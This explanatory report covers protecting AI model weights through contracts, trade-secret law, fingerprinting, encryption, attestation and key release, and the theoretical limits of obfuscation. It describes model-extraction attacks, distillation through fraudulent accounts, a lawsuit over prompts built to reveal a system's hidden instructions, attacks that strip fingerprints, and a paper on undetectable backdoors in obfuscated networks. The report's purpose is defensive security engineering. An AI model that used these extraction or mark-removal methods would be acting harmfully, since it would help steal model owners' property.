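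### Training on a model's answers

Providers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs of the provider's models. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that providers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms of use, but that no model creator had sued for money or a court order to enforce them. They doubt such a suit would succeed. The provider probably has no copyright in the outputs, and several providers assign whatever rights they have to the user. Competition law may also make a ban on building a rival product unenforceable.

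Courts also disagree about whether a contract can restrict copying that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, although it assumed that copyright did not protect them. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim over copied song lyrics because it considered the claim too similar to a copyright claim. The outcome of an AI provider's contract claim might therefore depend on which court hears it.

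Henderson and Lemley see good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, which can discourage honest research and restrict competition. That concern is strongest for standard terms that millions of users accept without reading. The hospital's promise not to copy the X-ray model is easier to defend, because the two sides negotiated it and it covers one narrow task.

Trade secret law might offer another claim. The defendant would argue that the provider sold the answers openly and that studying a product's behaviour is lawful reverse engineering. The provider could reply that the defendant obtained the answers improperly. The US statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means, and the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed used fraudulent accounts.

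*Compulife v. Newman*, a case about insurance quotes, gives this argument some support. The defendants used a bot to collect millions of quotes from a public website. A US appeals court ruled in 2020 that taking so many could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated the database. But the bot copied data that Compulife had stored. Someone who distils a model collects new answers and trains different weights on them, so a court might not accept the comparison.

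Prompt extraction has also led to a lawsuit. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that someone at Pathway had used a doctor's identification number to get access and then entered prompts designed to make the system reveal its hidden instructions. The complaint relied partly on trade secret law. A prompt is easier to identify as a stolen secret than a model's general abilities are, because the owner can compare the text.

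No published judgment appears to decide whether distilling a model through its API is unlawful. Until one does, a provider should use its contract terms mainly as grounds for closing accounts and should not rely on recovering damages.

### Proving that a rival took the secret

xAI's suit against OpenAI failed for lack of evidence about what OpenAI had done. xAI accused its rival of hiring away employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 with permission to try again. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI", in the judge's words, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

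xAI filed a new version, which Lin dismissed on 15 June 2026. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the former xAI engineer Xuechen Li to reveal secrets about its Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed any. Asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises the ruling. Lin did not allow a third attempt and said that continuing would be "futile".

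The ruling depended on whether xAI had plausibly connected weights or source code to something OpenAI did. It did not decide whether either can be a trade secret. A model owner who finds its model's fingerprint in a rival's product would have much better evidence than a list of departing staff. It would still need to show how the rival got the copy and what the rival knew, and access and key-release logs help with this.

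A lawsuit can also expose the secret it is meant to protect. According to the European Union directive, fear of this exposure deters owners from suing, so the directive allows courts to restrict who sees the evidence. But the restricted group should include at least one person from each party, as well as the parties' lawyers. Someone at the rival company may therefore see part of the secret, so the owner should disclose only the weights or test results that the claim requires.

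### What a conviction achieved

Ding's case shows that criminal prosecution can succeed when the evidence is strong. In January 2026, a jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents he stole described the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres rather than the weights of a model.

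In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's espionage convictions. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as the crime requires. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

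Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Ding received one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

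Ding was sentenced about two and a half years after his arrest in March 2024. A prison term may deter an employee with a career to lose, but a model's commercial value can disappear before a case like this ends. An owner that wants to stop the sale of a copy needs to ask a civil court for an urgent order instead of waiting for a prosecutor.

### Strangers to the contract

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a hospital employee gives the X-ray model to a competitor, the company can sue the hospital for breach but not the competitor. Henderson and Lemley point out that a user can also post a model's answers online, where someone who never accepted the provider's terms can collect and train on them.

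US trade secret law also covers people who use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly or broke a duty of secrecy. An owner that finds its weights on a public site should therefore immediately notify the site and any companies known to be using them. Users who continue after a clear notice can hardly claim they had no reason to know. The notice should identify the file by its hash and explain why it belongs to the owner, without publishing the secret fingerprint tests.

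Speed also matters because leaked weights can lose trade secret protection. If enough people have downloaded the weights, a court may decide that the weights are now generally known. The person who leaked them remains liable, but the owner may have no trade secret claim against people who find them later. EU courts can also let someone who began using a secret in good faith pay compensation instead of stopping, if an order to stop would cause disproportionate harm.

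### Defendants abroad

The US trade secret statute applies to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court held that private owners can rely on this rule. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had used American trade shows to market products containing Motorola's stolen secrets, and this was enough for Motorola to recover profits from Hytera's sales worldwide.

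Winning a judgment is easier than collecting it. If the defendant has no money, customers or staff in the United States, the owner must ask a foreign court to enforce the American judgment, and many foreign courts are not obliged to do so. More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce arbitrators' awards under the New York Convention, so an arbitration clause can help against a foreign customer, but not against a thief who never signed the contract.

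Suing in the defendant's own country may be necessary, but the results are uncertain. China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) reports that the US trade office kept China on the list because of slow reform of intellectual property protection and long-standing concerns about trade secrets. The listing is one government's view of a rival's courts. Dubey finds that national differences and unresolved questions about which country's law applies still leave owners uncertain in cross-border cases within the EU.

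The US government has begun to use sanctions where lawsuits fall short. It imposed the first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. When the president names a foreign company in a report to Congress, the U.S. Code requires at least five penalties from a list that includes blocking the company's property.

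In October 2026, the State Department used the Act to sanction five Chinese entities connected with Ding: his own company, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China Money Network reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Such sanctions hurt a company that wants American investors, but they do not return a stolen model or compensate its owner, and the owner cannot impose them itself.

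These limits give the X-ray company a reason to check a customer before shipping the model. A lawsuit could hurt a hospital with a building, a reputation and a bank account in the same country, but a newly formed reseller with no assets has nothing to lose, however strict its contract. The company could ask such a reseller for a deposit or a bank guarantee, or offer it access only through an API.

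### Legal duties to secure the weights

The owners of the most capable models also have a legal duty to protect them. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's introduction lists model theft as one of the dangers and securing the weights as one way to address it. The rules cover any provider that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based.

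The word "adequate" leaves much open to interpretation. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code's cybersecurity requirements as extensive, but also warns that the Act relies heavily on companies to regulate themselves and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to supervise those companies. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

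Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers.

These duties affect where a provider can place a frontier model. A provider that ships the model to a customer's data centre must be able to explain to a regulator why the protection there is adequate, including against a customer with physical access. The X-ray model and the weld camera's classifier are far below the AI Act's threshold, so their owners do not have this duty. They have to protect their weights mainly because a court may later ask whether their measures were reasonable.

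## Assembling the layers

An owner has to fit the technical and legal measures into one release process. The order of the technical steps matters because each one changes the files that the next one works on.

### The order of work

1. Fingerprint the model while its weights are still in a form that the owner can train. Accuracy tests then cover the marked model, which is the one customers will get.
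2. Transform it by quantizing the weights and applying any scaling, reordering or renaming. Rounding can disturb both the answers and the fingerprint, so the owner should check both again here.
3. Compile it. The transformations work on layers and weights, which are hard to find again in machine code.
4. Encrypt the result, since no earlier step can work on encrypted weights, and then sign it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue through a manifest that contains a hash of every file, so changing one file afterwards invalidates the signature.
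5. Package the model with the software that will run it, and record the measurements of the finished image. A new driver would change them, so the package must be final before the owner can specify what to accept.
6. Attest the machine, which means comparing its evidence with those measurements.
7. Release the key. This comes as late as possible because the owner can repeat or cancel every earlier step but cannot take back a key that has leaked.
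8. Monitor from the first key request, including requests made during testing, so that the record has no gap.

If each customer's copy is fingerprinted, a compiled program that contains the weights needs a separate build for every fingerprint. If the weights are in a separate encrypted file, the owner can approve one software image for all customers and vary only that file. NVIDIA allows for this, since the virtual machine can fetch the weights after it starts.

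Updating a release means returning to an earlier step. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, new weights require a new release policy and the retirement of old keys, and a change to the verifier requires repeating both the tests that should succeed and those that should fail. NVIDIA also advises keeping the values needed to return to the previous version. This can conflict with rollback prevention, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. The owner can keep the old values but approve a return only to versions without known flaws.

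### Which measure covers which attack

In the table, "prevents" means the attacker gets nothing usable while the measure holds. "Slows" means copying takes more time or money, "detects" means the measure produces evidence, though perhaps only after the loss, and "compensates" means the owner may have a legal claim. A dash means little or no effect.

| Attack path | Encryption and key release | Obfuscation and compilation | Protected hardware | Fingerprints | Logs and query limits | Contract and law |
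|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Prevents | Slows | Prevents, by guarding the key | Detects | — | Compensates |
| Reading memory | — | Slows | Prevents | Detects | — | Compensates |
| Physical probing | — | Slows | Slows | Detects | Detects, if someone records each opening of the machine | Compensates |
| Insider leak | Slows | — | — | Detects, if the copy is marked | Detects | Compensates |
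| Stolen signing key | Slows | Slows | — | Detects | Detects | Compensates |
| Copying through queries | — | — | — | Detects, if the mark is in the answers | Slows and detects | Compensates, if a court accepts the claim |

The insider here is one of the owner's employees, who can reach the weights before they are encrypted. Protection on the customer's server cannot stop this employee, and the fingerprint in a customer's copy does not help if the employee takes the unmarked master copy. The owner can partly address this by marking the master copy too and giving fewer people access to it.

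Someone who steals a signing key can make altered software look like the owner's. Oesch and colleagues point out that a check for approved software does not help when that software is malicious. A key service that checks only the signature would send the model key to the thief's program. If the service also requires the software's measurement to exactly match an entry on a list, the thief has to get a new entry added, which is harder if different people control the list and the signing key.

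### Measures that help each other

Attestation logs can help a model's owner prove that a customer broke the contract. NVIDIA recommends recording the virtual machine's identity, the image version, the measurement, the policy version, the decision, the time and the reason for any refusal. Suppose the hospital's contract for the X-ray model allows two named servers, and the log contains a request from a third with an altered virtual machine image. The company then has evidence of a breach without seeing any scans. The hospital might argue that the company wrote the log, so both sides should keep signed copies. A log with no irregularities is weaker evidence that the hospital complied, because an attacker who forges a measurement, as in DDRop, leaves an entry that looks normal.

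Cheng and colleagues combine technical and contractual measures more tightly in OML 1.0. The fingerprint exposes unreported use, and the owner can then collect from the host's deposit without a lawsuit.

Two technical measures can also complement each other if they fail in different ways. Jain and colleagues describe how confidential mode may leave the weights unencrypted in the graphics chip's memory. Their tool, CloakLM, scatters the weights across that memory and moves them periodically. The serving software keeps a map of their locations, so someone who copies the raw memory gets the pieces without the map.

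In a test of CloakLM, the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. The attack grouped neighbouring pieces of memory and tried different orders until the model gave that answer. Without CloakLM, it rebuilt as much as 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, it could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. Those 64 megabytes consist of 32 pieces of 2 megabytes each, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. Moving the pieces once every 1,000 inference steps had a negligible effect on speed.

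An attacker with the public base model might not need to guess the order, though. If the owner only fine-tuned that model, each piece should still resemble the matching public weights, so the attacker could place the pieces one at a time. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and exclude attackers who control the serving machine's operating system and can read the map.

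CloakLM also fills the link between processor and graphics chip with dummy traffic, to slow anyone copying memory over it. The dummy traffic would probably work poorly with confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption on this link uses only about one processor core per graphics chip, so dummy traffic would compete with real data. Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S chips, which have no confidential mode, so the combination still needs testing. An owner could start with the scattering alone.

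### Measures that interfere

Compilers remove operations that do not affect a program's result, and much obfuscation consists of such operations. An optimising compiler may delete a dummy layer whose output is never used, or drop both steps when a program multiplies a value by 0.5 and then by 2. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn that some obfuscation does not survive compilation. Their design obfuscates the model, compiles it, and then obfuscates the compiled program. Reviewers should examine the finished program, because the compiler may have removed obfuscation that is present in the source code.

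A stored hash cannot verify weights that change at runtime, so Oesch and colleagues suggest checking the original model and the code that transforms it instead. The device would have to distinguish a legitimate change from a replaced model without revealing the secret transformation. They call this a research problem, so an owner deploying a model today should choose between weights that change at runtime and a simple hash check.

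Confidential mode blocks tools that developers use to find slow code, including, according to NVIDIA, its profiler Nsight Systems. Asad and Grunseid report that timers on the graphics chip can return negative durations. The restriction is deliberate, because precise timings can leak secrets, but it can also cause software that times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest to pick the wrong one. Developers can do most of their tuning with confidential mode off and then measure total throughput with it on. Asad and Grunseid used a debug mode to trace individual commands. This is reasonable on a test machine, but the production policy should deny a key to any machine in debug mode.

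Transformations can also damage marks. *Prompt2Fingerprint* warns that quantization can alter or erase a fingerprint, but recent measurements mostly show that marks remain detectable. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that detection stayed high after quantization to 8 and 4 bits for its own watermark and the others it tested. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), detection weakened at those precisions but still worked.

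Adding neurons is riskier for watermarks that the owner reads directly from the weights. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) made all nine watermarks it tested unreadable by inserting dummy neurons, without making the model less useful. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) later reversed such changes, raising watermark scores from about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give, back to about 1. An owner that keeps a record of the neurons it adds for protection can reverse the change more easily than those researchers could. Watermarks in the model's answers are unaffected as long as the answers stay the same.

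Training for another purpose can also remove a mark. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) found conflicts between ownership marks and two other kinds of protection. One was adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist images built to fool it. The maker of a nudity detector would want that resistance, but the training can suppress the planted responses that many watermarks use.

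*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) gives a rule for predicting such conflicts. Two defences that act at the same stage (before, during or after training) conflict if the later one changes the whole model or dataset. Defences that act at different stages conflict if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. The rule was 86% accurate on 30 previously unexplored combinations, compared with 36% for the simpler assumption that only defences at different stages are compatible. The tests used small image classifiers, and the rule does not cover encryption or hardware, so it is best used to decide which combinations to test first.

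Privacy terms can forbid the monitoring that would reveal that someone is building a surrogate model. NVIDIA recommends leaving prompts and answers out of the logs by default. The model owner decides which events the software reports, but the machine's operator decides whether to collect them, so the contract has to require the operator to do so. The X-ray company could have its software report only the number of requests per day. If a hospital that takes 400 scans a day sends 50,000 requests, the company has a reason to ask why, and it hasn't seen any patient's data.

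Even attestation uses some customer data. Under NVIDIA's product terms, its attestation service may collect the customer's IP address and certificates that identify individual graphics chips. A contract that forbids any device data from leaving the building would prohibit using that service, so the parties should list these items as exceptions or run the verifier locally.

### Three complete stacks

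| Step | Translation app on a phone | X-ray model in a hospital | API service on rented servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | One per release, or per account if the app downloads its model | One per hospital | One that carries over to surrogate models |
| Transform and compile | Quantize, obfuscate and compile | Compile for speed; scatter the weights in memory if tests support it | Only for speed |
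| Encrypt | Key in the phone's hardware key store | Key held by the company | Key held by the owner, not the cloud company |
| Run | Ordinary processor, with private slices in a TEE if the phone maker allows it | Confidential virtual machine and graphics chips | The same, or the owner's own servers |
| Release the key | After a check of the app and account | After attestation, to listed processors with current firmware | After attestation, to the owner's image |
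| Monitor | Licence renewals and rival apps | Key requests, request counts and openings of the server | Accounts, volumes and patterns across accounts |
| Contract | Ban on extraction | Negotiated secrecy, audit and deletion terms | Ban on training competing models |

The phone app faces every type of attacker, so the developer should favour cheap measures that defeat mass copying. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study that analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Compiling the model so that the app contains no standard model file may keep it from being found in a search on that scale. The developer should rely less on the licence check, because DeMistify's scripts can help attackers bypass such checks while reusing the app's own code. An app store usually gives everyone the same file, so the developer can give each user's copy of the model its own fingerprint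 only if the app downloads the model after installation.

For the hospital deployment, the company should spend most of its money on attestation, key release and the contract. Heavy obfuscation would add little protection against a hospital that follows the rules, and would make faults harder to find on a machine where profilers do not work. The company should reconsider if it sells to a less trustworthy customer, because obfuscation would then delay copying somewhat if the hardware protection failed. The hospital's physical control of the server remains the weak point, so the stack includes a record of each time the server is opened.

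The API service can leave out obfuscation because customers never receive the model file. The main threats are surrogate models and people with access to the servers, so the owner should limit what customers can collect and restrict which employees and programs can read the weights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that users can often recover an agent's hidden prompt through carefully written questions, and that such prompts contain business logic. The owner should therefore put passwords and valuable methods in ordinary server code instead of the prompt.

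### Acceptance tests

The first tests should establish that the system refuses when it ought to. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires that such tests "must fail closed", meaning that any doubt leaves the machine without a key. These examples come from NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*:

| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
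| Start the approved image | The service releases a harmless test key | Attestation decision and release log |
| Alter the disk image or the number of virtual processors | No key | Refusal that names the changed measurement |
| Turn off the graphics chip's confidential mode | No key | Device state or reason for refusal |
| Use expired attestation data | Attestation fails | Verifier's error |
| Disable the model's key | The model does not start | Refusal and start-up error |
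| Try to log in, debug or dump memory | The attempt fails or follows the emergency procedure, and exposes no key or weights | Record of the attempt |

A stack can pass all of these and still lose its weights to someone who attacks in a way the designers did not expect. The owner therefore also needs to test the stack against an adaptive attacker, who studies the design and changes tactics to suit it. For example, Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting methods, many of which had passed tests with ordinary fine-tuning. Between 94 and 100% of the fingerprint checks failed for nine of the methods, and 65% failed for the tenth.

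For the weld camera, the manufacturer could hire a team that did not build the protection and give it two cameras, the design documents and the obfuscation tools, but no keys. The two sides should agree beforehand on the team's budget and on what counts as a pass. For example, the protection might pass if the team needs more than four months, the time between new models, to recover the model. At the end, the manufacturer compares the recovered model with the best one the team could build from public material. If the recovered model finds faults no better than the public one, losing it is a minor loss.

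The team should then repeat the attack with one measure removed at a time. Suppose the attack takes three days against compilation alone, four against obfuscation alone, and four and a half against both. Compilation then adds only half a day to obfuscation, perhaps because the same debugging tool defeats both. The manufacturer might keep compilation for its speed, but it should not add the separate times together and advertise seven days of protection.

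Oesch and colleagues, at Oak Ridge, warn against "assuming that individually effective mechanisms provide additive protection". They want researchers to test whether the benefit of a combination persists against adaptive attackers, while also measuring the energy and memory it uses and the delay it adds. Such a test can show that stacking adds little protection, as when Collapse defeated four stacked masks almost as easily as one.

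### Signs that a stack protects only on paper

- The app contains the key that decrypts its own model.
- The key service has never refused a request, even in a test.
- The build server holds the unencrypted weights, and nobody can list who has access to it.
- The owner tested the fingerprint on the trained model but never on the version it shipped.
- The policy still accepts debug mode or old firmware because of a "temporary" exception.
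- One administrator can approve a new measurement, release a key and delete the log.
- The security document names products and encryption standards but no attacker, budget or test result.

A reviewer can check several of these measures within a day by asking for the log of the last refused key request and watching the owner disable a test model's key. If the test model still starts the next morning, the owner does not control key release, even if the design documents describe that control.

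## Why no combination stops an attacker who controls the machine

Every measure in the earlier sections fails against some attacker with enough access. That record alone does not rule out a better combination next year, since somebody might repair each broken scheme. The general argument against a complete defence has four steps:

1. Whoever runs the model must hold something that computes it, and software alone cannot, in general, hide what that thing contains.
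2. Protected hardware can hide it, but the owner then has to trust a chip and its keys, and the attacker may have the chip.
3. Even a perfectly hidden model gives answers, and an attacker can learn from them.
4. The law acts after the copying, and only against people it can reach.

Researchers have proved part of the claim about software. The other claims depend on how chips, machine learning and courts work today, so new inventions could weaken them.

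### Programs that no obfuscator can hide

The theorem about software dates from 2001. The full version of the paper, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), sets three conditions for an ideal obfuscator. The disguised program must compute the same function as the original. It may be larger and slower, but only within reasonable bounds. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an attacker can efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Such a tool would reduce an attacker's white-box access to a model to black-box access.

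Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof uses two small programs built around two secret random strings, α and β:

- The lock returns β if its input is α. For any other input, it returns zeros.
- The tester takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the code of both programs can feed the lock to the tester and get a 1, which distinguishes it from a fake that always returns zeros. Disguising the lock makes no difference, because the tester only has to run it. Someone who can only send inputs almost certainly cannot tell the lock from the fake, because the lock returns zeros unless they guess α, and the tester returns 0 unless they write a program that happens to turn α into β. If the strings are 128 bits long, each guess has a chance of about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

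Barak and colleagues built a single program that no tool can hide by joining the lock and the tester with a switch that selects between them. An attacker can separate the two halves again and run the tester on the lock. If programs have a fixed input size, the disguised lock may be too big for the tester to take as input. The researchers solved this with pseudorandom functions, a standard cryptographic tool.

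They then built programs that are even harder to protect. An attacker can quickly reconstruct the original source code from any program that computes the same function, however scrambled, yet cannot learn even one particular bit about that code from queries alone. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or the disguised program makes occasional mistakes. If factoring large numbers is hard, some of these programs can be shallow networks of threshold units, which resemble simple artificial neurons. An owner therefore cannot assume that the theorem doesn't apply just because its program is a neural network.

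### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a tool that works on every program, but it leaves open whether a particular X-ray model can be hidden. The counterexample joins a password check to a program that tests password checks. Barak and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived", and no useful model has this structure.

Some programs are trivial to obfuscate in this sense. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 100 inputs by its own weight, then adding up the results and a constant. An attacker can recover the weights and the constant exactly with 101 queries, so reading the code would teach them nothing more. The undisguised code therefore already meets the definition of a virtual black box, but the owner has no secret left to protect. Obfuscation would be valuable for a model that is hard to learn from its answers and unlike the contrived examples. Nobody has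 shown whether a large trained network can be hidden in this way.

In an informal essay on the theorem, Barak contrasts "well-defined" security with "fuzzy" security, where an inventor makes vague claims, an industry adopts the product, somebody breaks it and the inventor adjusts it. The history of model obfuscation resembles the fuzzy kind. Barak argues that ordinary testing cannot make up for a missing definition. A program that adds numbers and has survived months of normal use will probably keep working for normal users, but a security product with the same record may still fail on the first day someone attacks it, because attackers look for inputs nobody has tried.

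Hiding how a program works also does not stop people from using it. Barak and colleagues imagine that Alice knows a fast way to factor numbers and sells Bob a program that uses it to break a type of encryption. Obfuscation might keep Alice's method secret, but Bob and anyone he gave a copy to could still use the program to break encryption. Likewise, obfuscating a model would not stop a thief who only wants to run it.

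### A weaker promise

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their theorem does not rule out. Take two programs, C₁ and C₂, of the same size *k* that always give the same answers. An obfuscator O achieves iO if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k),

where α(k) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in *k*. In practice, nobody could tell which of the two programs the owner had started with.

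The two-layer toy model from the section on obfuscation shows how little iO guarantees. It computes 4 × ReLU(3x + 1), and its rescaled version computes 8 × ReLU(1.5x + 0.5). The two always give the same output, so iO would hide which one the owner had used. But an obfuscator could meet the definition by turning both into ReLU(12x + 4), which anyone can read, run and fine-tune. Barak and colleagues make the same point in general form with an obfuscator that replaces each program with the alphabetically first one of the same size that computes the same function. That obfuscator would take far too long to run, but it satisfies the definition, which does not require the result to be hard to read.

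The gap matters even more for a fine-tuned public model, because the owner's secret is the difference between the model's weights and the public ones. That difference changes the model's answers, and the definition does not directly cover two programs that give different answers.

A more encouraging result is that efficient iO can make two programs roughly as hard to tell apart as any other method can, provided the owner first pads them to a suitable size. It is therefore the best general obfuscator anyone can hope for, although nobody can say in advance how much it would hide about a given model.

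Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would also interfere with some watermarks. If an owner marks a model without changing any of its answers, the marked model and an unmarked one padded to the same size would look the same after iO, so the mark would be unreadable. A thief with an efficient obfuscator could use it to make such a mark unreadable in a stolen copy. Marks that change some answers could survive, because the obfuscator has to preserve those answers.

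### From theory to working software

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) for ordinary logic circuits would also give a way to obfuscate neural networks. The method converts the network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

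After about twenty years of work, cryptographers know how to achieve indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) under reasonable assumptions, according to *Obfuscation* (2026) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He puts the running time somewhere above λ¹⁰, where λ is a measure of security usually set to 100 or 120. Even at λ = 100, that is more than 10²⁰. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he writes that running one of these schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

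Faster designs rest on weaker evidence. Diamond iO cuts the running time enormously by using newer, less tested assumptions, but it is still too slow to run. Another approach, local mixing, adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that do the same job. No proof ties its security to a well-known hard problem. Its designers hope to use AI to compress decades of attacks and repairs into a few years, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) calls "a wild and risky bet" in *Obfuscation (Part III)*. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that every current candidate based on lattices, a type of mathematics that should resist quantum computers, needs new assumptions, and that researchers have already broken many of these.

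Obfuscation is still far from handling inputs as large as those of deployed AI models. *Machina iO*, a roadmap from the Ethereum research group PSE, set a 2026 target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input. The small images that SafetyCore takes as input are about 1.2 million bits each, at eight bits per colour value.

The proven minimum overhead is much lower than this, which leaves plenty of room for better designs. Lu, Mazor and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that, under a standard assumption, efficient, secure iO must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit with *s* gates. For a billion gates, that is about 33 million, or 3%, up to a constant factor.

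Related tools are also improving quickly. *Stanford Professor's Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous* (Torpey, 2026) reports on a November 2026 design for witness encryption, which lets anyone with a valid solution to a stated problem decrypt a message. Its designers say it is practical on an ordinary laptop. An owner might one day use such a tool to release a model key only to someone who can prove payment, but the customer would then have the decrypted model. Owners cannot rely on iO today, but it may not stay impractical for decades.

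### Trusting a chip

The theorem about software does not apply to a protected processor, because the attacker never gets readable code. But the model's owner has to assume that the chip has no exploitable flaw, that its maker keeps the signing keys safe and that nobody tampers with the hardware. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers showed that several of these assumptions can fail. A customer who owns the server has physical access to the chip and can keep attacking it after each fix.

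Attestation also depends on the mathematics of digital signatures. In December 2026, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026) reported that unreleased models from the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems used for encryption online. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the companies' joint statement names no algorithm, describes no immediate threat to the public, and says the US government's new standards for quantum-resistant encryption are unaffected.

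The statement does not specify whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve signatures, which Intel and AMD servers commonly use to sign attestation evidence. A serious enough weakness in these signatures would let an attacker forge evidence without touching a chip. Owners should ask their suppliers when attestation will move to quantum-resistant signatures and whether that requires new processors.

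Protected hardware is still worth using against remote intruders, but the model's owner should identify the companies and people it must trust when using that hardware, and check whether the customer is one of them.

### Learning from the answers

Even if the chip or the obfuscator worked perfectly, the attacker could still send inputs to the model and train a surrogate on its answers, as the distillation campaigns against commercial APIs have shown. The ideal obfuscator that Barak and colleagues ruled out would also have allowed this.

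Software alone cannot enforce a query limit built into the hidden program because, as Vitalik Buterin points out, an obfuscated program cannot prevent anyone from copying it. If the program stops after 10,000 answers, the attacker can save a copy before asking the first question and restore it after the last. A reliable counter has to be somewhere the attacker cannot reset it, such as on a protected chip, which the owner must again trust, or on the owner's server, which rules out offline use.

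The main weakness in the argument that an attacker can copy a model by training a surrogate on its answers is that surrogates are often worse than the originals. An owner whose model has broad, expensive abilities might reasonably expect a surrogate to fall short, but the owner still has to test this because a rival may want only one of those abilities.

### When the law arrives

The law can sometimes act before the whole loss has occurred. A court can order a rival to stop selling a copy, and a host that has paid a deposit has money at stake before it breaks any rule. Cheng and colleagues call the protection in their OML 1.0 scheme "next-day security" because the owner aims to detect and punish violations but accepts that it cannot stop the first one.

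Combining technical and legal measures works for a hospital with a signed contract, but it does little against someone who buys a used camera, extracts the model and posts it anonymously.

### Computing on encrypted weights

The strongest technical defense lets the customer run the model without decrypting it. With fully homomorphic encryption, the owner encrypts the weights and publishes them with a public key. The customer encrypts an input with that key, and the customer's machine uses the encrypted weights and input to compute an encrypted answer. Only the owner has the secret key needed to decrypt the answer. Since the machine can produce only encrypted answers from the model, the owner does not need to trust the customer's processor.

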